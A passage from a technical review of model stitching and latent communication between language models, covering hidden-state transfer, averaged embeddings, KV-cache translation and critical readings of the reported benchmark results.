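The reason is largely geometrical. Ten cluster centres in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others with weights that sum to one. An affine map can then send them to any ten points. If the sender separates the classes cleanly, for whatever reason, the map only has to send each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the right label. A map can also be trained to produce wrong labels. Smith and colleagues joined a digit network to itself with a map trained to shift every digit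 to the next one, so that a 7 came out as an 8. This worked too, especially in later layers.

Using a random sender as the control doesn't expose the problem, because an untrained network doesn't separate the classes. A sender that separates them by an irrelevant cue, such as colour, would expose it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier studies, because these maps learned a task that the receiver had never performed, and plain noise clusters are much easier to classify than photographs. Senders and receivers with the same task may well have more in common, but a low stitching penalty can't establish that they do.

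Researchers disagree about whether a failed join is more informative than a successful one. Balogh and Jelasity think that a failure under task-loss matching can still be evidence against similarity, because even a map free to exploit the receiver did not work. Smith and colleagues reply that training may not have found a good map, and recent work on larger vision models supports their explanation.

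### Reproducing the receiver's states

Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined DINOv2, which learned from images alone, to SigLIP2, which learned from images and text. The models differed in both training data and objectives. The researchers used a two-layer network as the map and tested the joined model on classifying satellite images. When the models were joined at layer 2 of 24, with DINOv2 as the sender, a map trained by task-loss matching reached 25% accuracy. A map trained first to reproduce the receiver's final states, then on the task, reached 52% at the same layer. The first map's low accuracy was therefore due to how it was trained, and it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the two layers were incompatible.

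Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching at the join ruined accuracy at several layers where task-loss matching succeeded. Direct matching penalizes errors of the same size equally, even though they can affect the receiving network differently. If the next step is a ReLU, for example, −1 and −5 both become zero, so the difference between them has no effect, but the same difference between 1 and 5 remains. In Mai and colleagues' experiments, states that matched almost exactly at an early join could still lead to quite different final states, presumably because later layers amplified the remaining error.

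Errors also accumulate when a network contains many joins. In *Stitching for Neuroevolution*, Guijt, Alderliesten and colleagues (2024) combined two ImageNet networks into one, with 309 places where a signal could cross between them. Their search for good combinations worked better when it started with about six crossings in use than with about 31 or 155.

Mai and colleagues solved this by comparing states at the end of the receiver instead of at the join. This method needs no labels, and once they added a linear classifier, it gave 51% accuracy at layer 2, compared with 49% for matching at the join. With the extra training on the task, joins at layer 18 reached 72%, compared with only 47% and 54% for linear classifiers on the two original models.

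The map might have just learned to classify satellite images itself. To check this, Mai and colleagues inserted the same map into a single model, joining its early layers to its own late layers, and trained it the same way. Joins between different models did better than joins within one model at every position they tested, so the two models seem to contribute different information. This is a good reason to combine them, but it also means they have not learned the same thing.

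Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, designed a test for such differences. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's state is nearly the same as for the original image. The receiver may still respond to the two images quite differently. They train the map on the altered images, with the receiver's response to each as the target, and measure performance on ordinary images. If the receiver relies on something the sender ignores, the map learns the wrong targets and performance drops.

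In this test, networks that relied on different cues, such as colour and shape, no longer appeared interchangeable. Networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes, were also less like ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

### Joining language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined small and large models from the same family, which share a tokenizer and training data. They fitted two affine maps together, one up to the larger model and one down to the smaller. If a and b are the two models' hidden states for the same token, the maps minimise

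‖up(a) − b‖² + ‖down(b) − a‖² + α( ‖down(up(a)) − a‖² + ‖up(down(b)) − b‖² )

The first two terms are for direct matching, and the last two encourage each map to undo the other. The table gives the next-token prediction loss on web text (lower is better).

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
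| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original performance. That seems generous, since all six joined models did worse than both of the models they came from, though in one case by only 0.01. A loss of 2.36 is equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.28 to choosing among about 27. The joined models clearly worked, but running the smaller model alone would have taken less compute and given a lower loss.

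The maps lost little information. When Chen and colleagues mapped a state from the smaller model into the larger model's space and back, the smaller model's loss rose by less than 1%. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from how the larger model's late layers process the imported state.

Single features may be easier to transfer than whole states. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in a model's hidden space. If up(h) = hP + c, then a direction v in one model becomes vP in the other, because adding v to h changes the translated state by vP and the constant c cancels out.

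Chen and colleagues first used this to transfer sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find interpretable features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A transferred autoencoder was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because its directions are confined to a subspace with no more dimensions than the smaller model's hidden space. But using it as a starting point for further training reduced the computation needed to reach high accuracy by 30–50%. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly.

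Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from hidden states, also transferred well between the two Pythia models. Steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states, had more mixed results. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make one Gemma model answer in another European language and applied them to the other model. The vectors worked on average, but they succeeded almost fully for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following instructions about format transferred less well.

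Chen and colleagues cite two other 2025 papers, by Lee and colleagues and by Oozeer and colleagues, that used linear maps to transfer steering vectors between models of different sizes, including for safety purposes. The split between languages is a reason to test each such intervention separately.

Successful steering is also weak evidence that two models share a direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that vectors pointing in clearly different directions could produce the same behaviour. A transferred vector might therefore work even if the receiver would have used a different one.

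The region of the network where joining works appears to shrink when the models have less in common. *Ventriloquist LLMs* fitted affine maps between the final hidden states of separately trained language models and found that classification, and in some cases text generation, still worked. Transfer depended heavily on compatible tokenizers and was better from stronger models to weaker ones. But when the paper tried other layers, only the last one or two worked. This fits Roeder and colleagues' theorem about the last hidden state. The sender has done nearly all of its computation by the last layers, so the receiver can do little more than turn the result into words.

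### A close match that didn't help

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested whether a state translated from one language model could help another answer questions. The sender was Pythia-160M and the receiver was Pythia-410M. Both read the same passage and a question that required combining several facts from it. A linear map then translated the sender's states at layer 8 for use at layer 16 of the receiver. On states scaled to unit length, the translated states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the receiver's own.

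The table shows how often the receiver's response contained the correct answer.

| What the receiver got | Correct |
|---|---|
| Its own states, unchanged | 8.8% |
| A text message from the sender instead of the passage | 8.3% |
| Its own states plus a small amount of the translated ones | 9.3% |
| Translated states in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated states from a different question | 0.5% |
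| Random vectors of normal length | 0.0% |

Adding a little of the translated states produced a gain within the margin of error. Replacing the receiver's states with them destroyed its ability to answer. This was partly because the translated vectors were too short, with an average length of 0.85 compared with 68.7 for the receiver's own, but correcting the length hardly helped. The software wasn't at fault, because the receiver answered exactly as before when Zhang and Xin passed its own states through the same procedure.

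A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error at right angles to the true state, with about 23% of the true state's length, at every token. The hidden states of one model also often share a large common component, so even unrelated states can have a high cosine.

This result doesn't rule out such transfer. The receiver answered fewer than one question in ten correctly to begin with, so a benefit would have been hard to detect. The sender was the weaker model and had read the same passage, so it probably had nothing to add. The added states were at most about 1% as long as the receiver's own, which may have been too little to have any effect. Zhang and Xin limit their claim to this pair of models and this kind of map. They suggest training future maps on whether the receiver can use the result, although the studies of image networks show that such a map may learn to exploit the receiver instead.

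### Images as input to a language model

The most widely used joins are in chatbots that accept pictures. A vision model divides an image into patches and produces a vector for each. A small map converts these vectors to the width of the language model's token embeddings, and the language model then processes them along with the user's question. The map can be a single linear layer, but Mai and colleagues note that a two-layer network is common, as in the open model LLaVA-1.5.

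Training usually has two stages. In the first, developers freeze both models and use pairs of images and captions to train the map to produce vectors that lead the language model to the right caption. In the second, they train the map and the language model together on questions and instructions about images. This second stage breaks the first rule of stitching, because the receiver also adapts to the sender. It improves the product, but makes the result a worse test of whether the two models were compatible beforehand.

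This arrangement is closer to communication than the other joins described here, because the language model has to combine the imported vectors with a question that the vision model never received. It also uses only task-loss matching, so the vectors for a picture of a ferry don't have to resemble the embedding of the word "ferry", as long as the language model responds to them correctly.

Some systems use two vision models because each detects things the other misses, but this doubles the resources needed to process images. Mai and colleagues reduced this overhead by having both models share their early layers and using a stitch to connect those layers to the second model's late layers. In a LLaVA model, sharing 22 layers and keeping one separate required 4.3% more resources than a single vision model and gave 45% of the benefit of a full second one. Sharing 14 layers and keeping nine separate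 required 40% more resources and gave 84% of the benefit.

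## Sending hidden states between language models

### Averaged token embeddings

A chatbot that accepts pictures takes in vectors at the point where token embeddings normally enter. Language models can send each other messages the same way. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, did this for debates, in which models answer a question separately, see each other's answers and revise their own. Their method, CIPHER, skips the step that picks a single token. At each position the sender computes

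ē = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

where pᵢ is the probability of token i, eᵢ is its embedding and V is the size of the vocabulary. After "The last ferry leaves at", for example, the message might contain half of the vector for "nine", three tenths of the vector for "ten" and small amounts of everything else. The sender also uses this average as its own next input, so it doesn't commit to a token while it writes. At the end of the debate, the nearest token to each average gives a readable answer.

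CIPHER needs no translator between models that share a tokenizer. LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B have the same tokenizer but different embedding tables, so an average of one model's embeddings would be of little use to the other. Pham and colleagues instead averaged the receiver's embeddings, weighted by the sender's probabilities, which refer to the same tokens in both models. This doesn't work with different tokenizers, because the receiver's table may have no embedding for some of the sender's tokens.

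In debates between two copies of LLaMA2-70B, CIPHER scored 0.8 to 3.9 percentage points higher than text on five sets of questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 66.0% with CIPHER and 64.8% with text, a difference of two or three questions out of 200. When LLaMA-65B debated the stronger LLaMA2-70B on arithmetic, its accuracy rose from 35% to 62.5% with CIPHER and from 32.5% to 60.5% with text, so most of the improvement came from debating a stronger model.

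Some evidence supports Pham and colleagues' explanation that the averages help by preserving the sender's uncertainty. Using the averages only where the sender was unsure of the next token worked about as well as using them everywhere, while using them only where it was confident made the debates much less accurate.

### Replacing one state in the receiver

An averaged embedding contains only what the sender is about to say. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, argue that the middle and later layers know more than this, and that the last few layers discard whatever the next token doesn't need. Their method takes the message from before that point:

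1. The sender processes its prompt up to layer k. Its hidden state for the last token is the message.
2. The receiver processes its own prompt up to layer j and pauses.
3. The sender's state replaces the receiver's state for the last token. The receiver's other tokens keep their own states.
4. The receiver runs its remaining layers and writes its answer as usual.

The message is a single vector, with 4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, and neither model needs further training. The sender doesn't have to finish processing its prompt, which helps the method use less than a quarter of the computation needed to communicate in text.

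Ramesh and Li first tested it on two games between copies of one model. In Countries, the sender reads a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the receiver must say which country Alice is in. In Tip Sheets, the sender reads news about three companies, and the receiver must choose one to invest in. They also tried adding or averaging the two states instead of replacing one with the other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

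| What the receiver got | Countries, 3B | Countries, 8B | Tip Sheets, 3B | Tip Sheets, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 2 | 39 | 54 |
| Text from the sender | 69 | 77 | 74 | 86 |
| Sum of the two states | 34 | 71 | 50 | 86 |
| Average of the two states | 36 | 70 | 80 | 93 |
| Sender's state in place of its own | 78 | 83 | 90 | 96 |
| Both prompts in one model | 84 | 86 | 100 | 100 |

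The rise from 2% to 83% in Countries is good evidence of communication, because the receiver had no other way to learn where Alice was. The advantage over text is less certain, because it is six questions out of 100, and each score on so few questions has a margin of error of about seven points. Ramesh and Li also chose layer 26 for both models after trying every pair of layers up to 30 on these two games, which may have favoured their method.

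One vector seems to be enough to convey one fact but not a long document. In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) reran the single-vector method on tasks where the sender reads a document without seeing the question, so it can't select the details needed to answer it. The method beat sending nothing on some tasks but did much worse than their own method, which shares parts of the KV cache. CIPHER and text also came close to cache sharing on the two games and fell well behind on the longer tasks.

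Shi and colleagues also blame the replacement itself. They removed the states of individual tokens from Llama 3.1 8B and found that in later layers the most important state was the last token's, which the method overwrites. Ramesh and Li had assumed that the receiver could do without it because its other tokens still represent the question. That may be true of a question as short as "Which country is Alice located in?" but not of harder ones.

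Placing the states of all the sender's tokens before the receiver's own states avoids overwriting them. On HotpotQA, Shi and colleagues found that this worked only when the states came from the sender's early layers and went into the receiver's early layers. The receiver then has to repeat most of the sender's computation, so the method saves little compared with giving it the document.

### Between different models

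In their second experiment, Ramesh and Li used Llama 3.2 3B as the sender and Llama 3.1 8B as the receiver, and gave both models the same question. They compared this method with a two-round text debate on 100 questions from each of seven benchmarks. The last column shows the results with an added linear map from the sender's space to the receiver's.

| Task | 3B alone | 8B alone | Text debate | Hidden state | Hidden state with map |
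|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 79 | 84 | 80 | 85 | 87 |
| GSM8K | 58 | 60 | 75 | 64 | 66 |
| High-school psychology | 30 | 65 | 83 | 85 | 70 |
| Formal logic | 16 | 42 | 37 | 47 | 35 |
| College biology | 11 | 50 | 71 | 78 | 79 |
| Professional law | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Public relations | 26 | 53 | 63 | 74 | 63 |

Without the map, sending the hidden state beat debate on five tasks, tied on law and lost clearly on GSM8K. It may have lost there because mathematics problems take several steps, and a debate lets each model check the other's working. A single state taken before the sender has written anything can't contain that working.

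The map raised four scores and lowered three. Ramesh and Li suggest that the web sentences they used to fit it resembled some tasks more than others. They may also have used too few sentences, since they had 3,072, the same as the number of dimensions in the sender's state.

Surprisingly, the method worked without a map. The receiver's state has 4,096 numbers and the sender's has 3,072, so the sender's numbers overwrote the last 3,072 of the receiver's and left the first 1,024 unchanged. Ramesh and Li did the same between models from different families, again without a map. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the sender and Llama 3.2 3B as the receiver, the pair scored 75% on GSM8K, the same as text debate. The two models alone scored 20% and 58%.

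Ramesh and Li offer the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as one explanation, but even two models with identical geometry would usually need a rotation to align their hidden states.

The gains may have had little to do with what the sender's state contained. The 3B model alone scored 0% on law and 11% on biology, while guessing among four options would give 25%, so the scoring evidently missed many answers, probably because they were in the wrong format. A vector from the sender could raise the score by making the receiver write more steps or put its answer in the expected form, regardless of which question the vector came from.

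A mismatched-message control would test this, but Ramesh and Li did not include one. The control is hardly necessary for Countries, because only the sender has the information needed to answer. Some later experiments include such controls. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, also tests the receiver with messages from other examples, all zeros, random vectors and its own message.

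The GSM8K scores for the pairs outside the main Llama experiment are another reason for caution, because they may come from fewer than 100 questions. Every one is a multiple of five, which would be very unlikely with 100 questions.

The results also seem to conflict with those of Zhang and Xin, whose receiver gave almost no correct answers when they replaced its states with translated ones. This may be because Zhang and Xin replaced the state of every token, while Ramesh and Li replaced only one token's state. Even a partial replacement nearly halved the share of correct answers in Zhang and Xin's experiment, to 4.9%.

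### Interlat: teaching the receiver to use the message

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the receiver to use the vectors it is sent, whereas the receivers described so far were frozen models without such training. In its system, Interlat, the sender writes a plan for a task and sends the last-layer hidden state for each token of the plan, in order, about 440 vectors in all. A small network called an adapter rescales these vectors and combines information across them. The receiver then takes the adapted vectors as input after its own prompt, between two markers, as if they were token embeddings.

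Du and colleagues train the receiver and the adapter with a loss that has three parts:

- The task loss rewards the correct next action.
- The separation loss rewards the receiver for predicting different things when the message comes from another task. Without it, the receiver can learn to ignore the message.
- The alignment loss keeps the receiver's predictions close to those it would make from the same plan in words. Otherwise it could satisfy the separation loss by putting probability on odd tokens.

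In each training example, a random share of the message, from none to all of it, consists of ordinary token embeddings of the plan, which the receiver can already process. The rest consists of hidden states. For roughly the first 2,000 steps, the receiver responded the same way to the right message and the wrong one, and then it quite suddenly learned to tell them apart.

Du and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating something and putting it away. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in the benchmark's two test sets, "seen" and "unseen".

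| Receiver | Qwen 7B, seen | Qwen 7B, unseen | Llama 8B, seen | Llama 8B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with hidden states | 70.5 | 65.4 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| The same receiver, message removed | 62.1 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 58.4 |
| The same receiver, message from another task | 61.4 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 63.4 |
| Trained and tested with plans in text | 67.1 | 64.9 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| Trained and tested without any plan | 65.7 | 62.7 | 67.2 | 70.3 |

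Comparing the first two rows overstates the message's value, because it takes the message away from a receiver that has learned to depend on it. A receiver that learned to do the tasks without a plan is a fairer baseline. Compared with this receiver, hidden states added 3.5 to 5 points on seen tasks, but on unseen tasks they added 2.7 points for Qwen and only 0.6 for Llama. The benefit was larger for a small Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, which completed 57.5% of unseen tasks with hidden states, 50.8% with text plans and 50.3% without a plan.

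The content of the message mattered less on unseen tasks than on seen ones. When Du and colleagues gave the 7B Qwen receiver random vectors with the same mean and covariance as a real message, it completed 64.9% of unseen tasks, almost as many as with the real message. On seen tasks, the random vectors lowered its completion rate from 70.5% to 65.7%.

On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the receiver solved 36.9% with hidden states, 38.4% with text plans and 36.3% with no plan. On the hardest level, it did better with hidden states than with text plans, but by less than one percentage point.

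A Llama receiver learned to use hidden states from Qwen, a separately trained model. It completed 71.0% of seen tasks and 71.4% of unseen ones, slightly more than with states from a Llama sender. CIPHER couldn't have connected the two models because they have different tokenizers. But Llama did nearly as well on unseen tasks without a plan, so only the result on seen tasks provides much evidence of communication between the models.

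Du and colleagues then shortened the messages. They froze the receiver and trained a new sender to produce a few vectors directly, feeding each hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing text. The training favored messages that led the receiver to the right action and to roughly the same predictions as the full message. Eight vectors took 0.2 seconds to produce, compared with 9.2 seconds for the full message. With eight vectors, Qwen completed 66.4% of seen tasks, keeping about half of the full message's improvement over no message. On unseen tasks it completed 60.5%, slightly less than with no message. Even with 128 vectors, it completed only 62.9% of unseen tasks, so the compressed messages may not carry over well to new situations.

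### A chess network as the sender

Text plans are a strong alternative to hidden states when the sender is a language model, because it can write down most of what matters, but a chess network can't write at all. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh et al., 2026) connects the chess network Lc0 to the language model Qwen3. The paper's system, LLAMIA, passes on the network's internal state as well as the usual text, which lists the best moves with their probabilities and evaluations.

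The state consists of 1,024 numbers from the second-to-last layer. A three-layer network called LatentBridge turns them into 32 vectors, each the same size as a Qwen3 token embedding. This gives the language model more positions to attend to, though it can't add information to the state. Performance improved as Harini and colleagues increased the number of vectors from 4 to 32, but 64 vectors did no better than 32.

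Training has two stages, and the chess network stays frozen in both. The first stage uses 5 million positions to train only the bridge, which learns to produce vectors that make the frozen language model output the engine's preferred moves. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the bridge and the language model together on the final tasks. The language model controls when the engine is called, and can call it on the current position or on positions that a move would lead to.

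To measure what the vectors add, Harini and colleagues trained a second system in the same way, with the same language model and data, but gave it only the text. They also trained a version with only the vectors. The table gives the results for the 14-billion-parameter model. Higher is better in every row.

| Task | Text only | Vectors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a human player's move (% correct) | 45.0 | 52.7 | 53.3 |
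| The same in unfamiliar kinds of game | 39.2 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Ranking puzzles by difficulty (rank correlation) | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Ranking puzzles by how interesting players find them | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Explaining a move (overlap with human explanations) | 33.2 | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| Commentary on a whole game (score from an AI judge) | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The version with only vectors scored nearly as well as the full system on every task, so the text added very little. Harini and colleagues kept the text because the language model sometimes lost track of the board without it. Some of the paper's other tables give different scores for the full system, but it still beats the text-only version in them.

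Extra vectors alone don't explain the gain. When the 32 vectors came from an encoder that represents the board but can't play, the system did worse than the text-only version on every task except puzzle interest, where both scored 0.08. Replacing eight of the 32 vectors during training with vectors from other examples lowered the correlation for puzzle interest from 0.52 to 0.38. The AI judge's commentary scores call for more caution because a judge of the same kind supplied the training reward. However, 12 skilled players also preferred the full system's commentary in 72% of 180 comparisons.

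The size of the gap depends partly on what the text contained. Harini and colleagues argue that a puzzle's interest depends on how the engine spreads its probabilities over all the moves, but the summary lists only the top few, and a longer text could list them all. The experiment therefore shows that the vectors beat a summary of about 150 tokens, but it doesn't rule out that words could have conveyed the same information.

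The vectors also changed how the language model used the engine. With text alone, it adopted the engine's top move in 62–76% of cases on every task. With the vectors, it often tried alternative moves when writing commentary and often rejected the engine's choice when predicting what a human would play. The method also worked for Go, where the system predicted 48–50% of human moves, compared with 36–39% with text alone.

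### What receiver training changes

With training, the two models do not need matching coordinates. When Du and colleagues left out the adapter, the Qwen receiver completed only 4% of household tasks, even though the sender was a version of the same model. With an adapter and training, a receiver could use states from another model family, and in the chess system even states from a network that had never processed language.

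Systems that train the receiver are weak evidence for convergence, because the receiver can learn what the sender's vectors mean much as it learned its own token embeddings, by seeing which outputs they should lead to. The sender only has to encode the relevant information consistently. Lc0 and Qwen3 may share some structure, but LLAMIA would probably have worked without it. A frozen receiver that correctly uses another model's state without any map is stronger evidence, because the two models must already have had a good deal in common.

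Interlat's separation loss directly rewards the receiver for responding differently to a message from the wrong task, so part of any performance drop in a mismatched-message test results from that training. The drop shows that the receiver is sensitive to the message, but showing that the message improves performance requires a comparison with a receiver trained without messages.

One drawback is that the receiver learns to read a particular sender's hidden states. If developers retrain that sender from a new random start, they will probably need to retrain the connection too. Freezing both language models and training only the parts between them takes less computation. *From Recursion to Convolution* (openJiuwen Team, 2026) does this for groups of language models with hidden states of different widths, and treats a learned map as necessary for one model to use another's states. It reports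 a 5% improvement on mathematics problems over an earlier system that also exchanged hidden states, but this comparison doesn't show whether either system does better than exchanging text. Freezing the receiver preserves its other abilities, but a map trained only on the final answer can still learn to produce whatever states lead the receiver to that answer, as the stitching experiments with image networks showed.

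## Translating one model's cache for another

As Liu points out, a hidden state lacks the keys needed to attend to earlier tokens, so a receiver that gets only one hidden state can't look back at the text the sender read. The KV cache contains those keys for every token at every layer. It is also much larger: for a 1,000-token document, the cache of Qwen3-8B contains about 74 million numbers, while the messages in Ramesh and Li's experiments contained about 4,000.

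The cache adds no facts to the text, since anyone with the same model and text can recompute it, but it does contain the results of the model's processing. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen3 model some sample questions with answers, followed by a new question, and then deleted the samples' part of the cache before the model answered. Accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, was 58.4% without the samples, 63.4% with their part of the cache kept, and 62.3% with it deleted. Most of the benefit remained after the deletion, evidently because the samples had already influenced the keys and values of the new question.

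### Four mismatches

**Layers.** Suppose the sender is Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, and the receiver is Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Fu and colleagues match the last layers with each other and work backwards, so the receiver's first eight layers get nothing from the sender. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matches layers by relative depth, so layer 18 of the receiver takes its keys and values from layer 14 of the sender. Fu and colleagues found matching from the end slightly better, but *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) found relative depth better in most of its tests.

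Each layer divides its keys and values among several attention heads, and the number of heads varies between models. If the sender has four and the receiver eight, Chen and colleagues' method uses every sender head twice. When the numbers are reversed, it uses only half of the sender's heads.

Many models record a token's position by rotating its key through angles that grow with the position. A translator therefore has to undo the sender's rotation, convert the key and apply the receiver's rotation. Values are not rotated, so the translator can convert them directly.

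*Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (Yun, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence "The unbelievable result." to show how two tokenizers can split the same text differently.

| Character where the token ends | Token in Qwen3 | Token in Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The | The |
| 9 | – | unbel |
| 12 | – | iev |
| 16 | unbelievable | able |
| 23 | result | result |
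| 24 | full stop | full stop |

The method pairs tokens that end at the same character. For example, Ministral splits "unbelievable" into "unbel", "iev" and "able", while Qwen3 uses a single token. If Ministral is the sender, Qwen3's token gets the keys and values of "able", which can reflect the whole word because "able" can attend to the tokens before it. If Qwen3 is the sender, it has no token that ends where "unbel" or "iev" does, so both get the keys and values of "The", the last token before them that ends at the same character in both models.

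Pairing tokens correctly can matter more than the choice of map. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) used a linear map only within model families. Yun and colleagues applied it to translate caches from Ministral 3 14B to Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B solved 7% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems when they paired tokens in order, and 87% when they paired them by character, close to the 90% it solved when it read the problems itself.

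### Cache-to-Cache

Fu and colleagues' system, Cache-to-Cache, adds information from the sender's cache to a cache that the receiver has already built:

1. Both models read the same question.
2. The system converts each receiver token back into letters and splits them with the sender's tokenizer. If this gives several tokens, it uses the longest.
3. It matches the two models' layers, starting from the last.
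4. At each matched layer, a small network called a fuser takes both caches and computes a correction. The fuser weights the correction separately for each head, depending on the input, and a gate either admits or blocks it for the whole layer.
5. The receiver answers from its own cache plus the corrections.

For layer n of the receiver, matched with layer m of the sender, this gives

C_fused = C_receiver,n + F_n(C_receiver,n, C_sender,m)

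Fu and colleagues keep both language models frozen and train only the fusers and gates, on 500,000 examples from a general instruction dataset, to make the receiver predict the right response. Training took 45 to 54 GPU hours, but accuracy was already about as high after seven to nine.

The table gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests: OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Redux and C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions). The receiver was always Qwen3-0.6B, which averaged 37.0% on its own.

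| Sender | Sender alone | Text message | Cache-to-Cache | Speed compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.6 | 42.6 | 48.0 | 3.5 times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.4 | 42.4 | 46.6 | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3-4B base model | 2.6 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 14.4 times |

The base model scored so low on its own because it often didn't follow the instructions. Cache-to-Cache is faster than exchanging text mainly because the sender doesn't have to write anything. With Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Redux, a text exchange took 1.6 seconds, including 1.3 seconds for the sender to write, while Cache-to-Cache took 0.45 seconds.

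The text messages were a weak baseline because Fu and colleagues told the sender to describe the most essential background knowledge in one sentence without giving the answer. The cache had no such restriction, so it could carry any preference the sender had formed among the options.

### A second reading of the same question

Since the receiver has already read the whole question, a gain in accuracy doesn't have to come from the sender. Fu and colleagues checked this by pairing Qwen3-0.6B with a second copy of itself. The receiver's average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 46.4%. Using Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender added only another 1.5 points, so the trained fuser produced most of the gain without a different model. Ordinary fine-tuning of the receiver on the same data reached 41.5%.

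A stronger sender can contribute more. With a larger fuser and Qwen3-4B as the sender, the 0.6B receiver's score on ARC-Challenge rose from 41% to 81%, which extra training alone is unlikely to explain. But the 4B model scored 87% by itself and took about the same time, so letting it answer would have been simpler in this case.

Cache-to-Cache depends heavily on the receiver's own cache. When Fu and colleagues replaced that cache with a projection of the sender's, average accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues tested the complete system with a receiver that had not seen the question, a use it wasn't designed for. The system solved at most 3% of the competition problems in MATH-500.

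Chen and colleagues also measured how much of a cache the receiver needs when it can see the question and when it can't. To avoid any translation error, they used two copies of Qwen3-4B, whose cache has 288 parts (eight heads in each of 36 layers). When the receiver could see the question, it scored 88.3% on GSM8K with ten selected parts and 91.7% with the whole cache. When it couldn't, its accuracy was still low with 150 parts. A receiver that can see the question can therefore score well even if the message contains very little.

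### Mixture-of-Translators

Lee and colleagues designed their system, Mixture-of-Translators, for groups of models that need the same long document. Each model would normally build and store its own cache of the document. Their system stores one model's cache and translates it for the others when they need it:

1. The sender reads the document and builds its cache.
2. Translators convert the keys and values from a block of neighbouring layers. By default, the block covers about 30% of the matched layers.
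3. The receiver processes the document as well, a step Lee and colleagues call replay. In the translated layers, it attends to the translated keys and values. In all the others, it computes its own.
4. The receiver reads the question and answers it.

So the receiver processes the document as text. Replay takes less compute than ordinary reading because, above the two lowest layers, each token attends only to the earlier tokens that had the most weight in the sender's attention. But the receiver still computes most of the cache it uses to answer.

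Each translator combines a token's keys from the chosen layers of the sender and outputs keys for the matching layers of the receiver. It does the same separately for the values. A router gives every translator a score for each token, keeps the K translators with the highest scores and rescales those scores to sum to one. If z is the token's cache and g_m the rescaled score of translator Tr_m, the output is

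Tr(z) = Σ g_m(z) Tr_m(z), over the K chosen translators

Different tokens may need different conversions, so the default setup has two translators and chooses one for each token. The benefit is small. Across six pairs of small models, using two translators instead of one changed the F1 score by at most 0.01. In a larger test, choosing one translator per token gave 51% accuracy, compared with 49% for using both equally.

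The training loss seems to matter more. It compares the receiver's hidden states during replay, ĥ_ℓ, with the states h_ℓ that it has when it reads the same text normally:

L = Σ ‖ĥ_ℓ − h_ℓ‖², over the layers above the first translated one

Lee and colleagues use what they call a context correction loss, which penalises a translation for any later departure from the receiver's normal computation, even if the translated keys and values look accurate. They measure this departure by comparing the keys and values at each layer, which the model computes from the hidden states. They also train the translators to help the receiver predict the text that follows. The correction loss improved results even with a single translator.

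### Too early or too late

The choice of layers to translate involves two kinds of error. Let s_ℓ be the difference between the receiver's normal hidden state and its state with the translated cache at layer ℓ. Every layer adds something to the hidden state it receives, h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)). If a difference between two inputs to F_ℓ changes its output by at most δ times that difference, then the error grows by at most a factor of 1 + δ per layer:

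‖s_L‖ ≤ (1 + δ)^(L−T) ‖s_T‖

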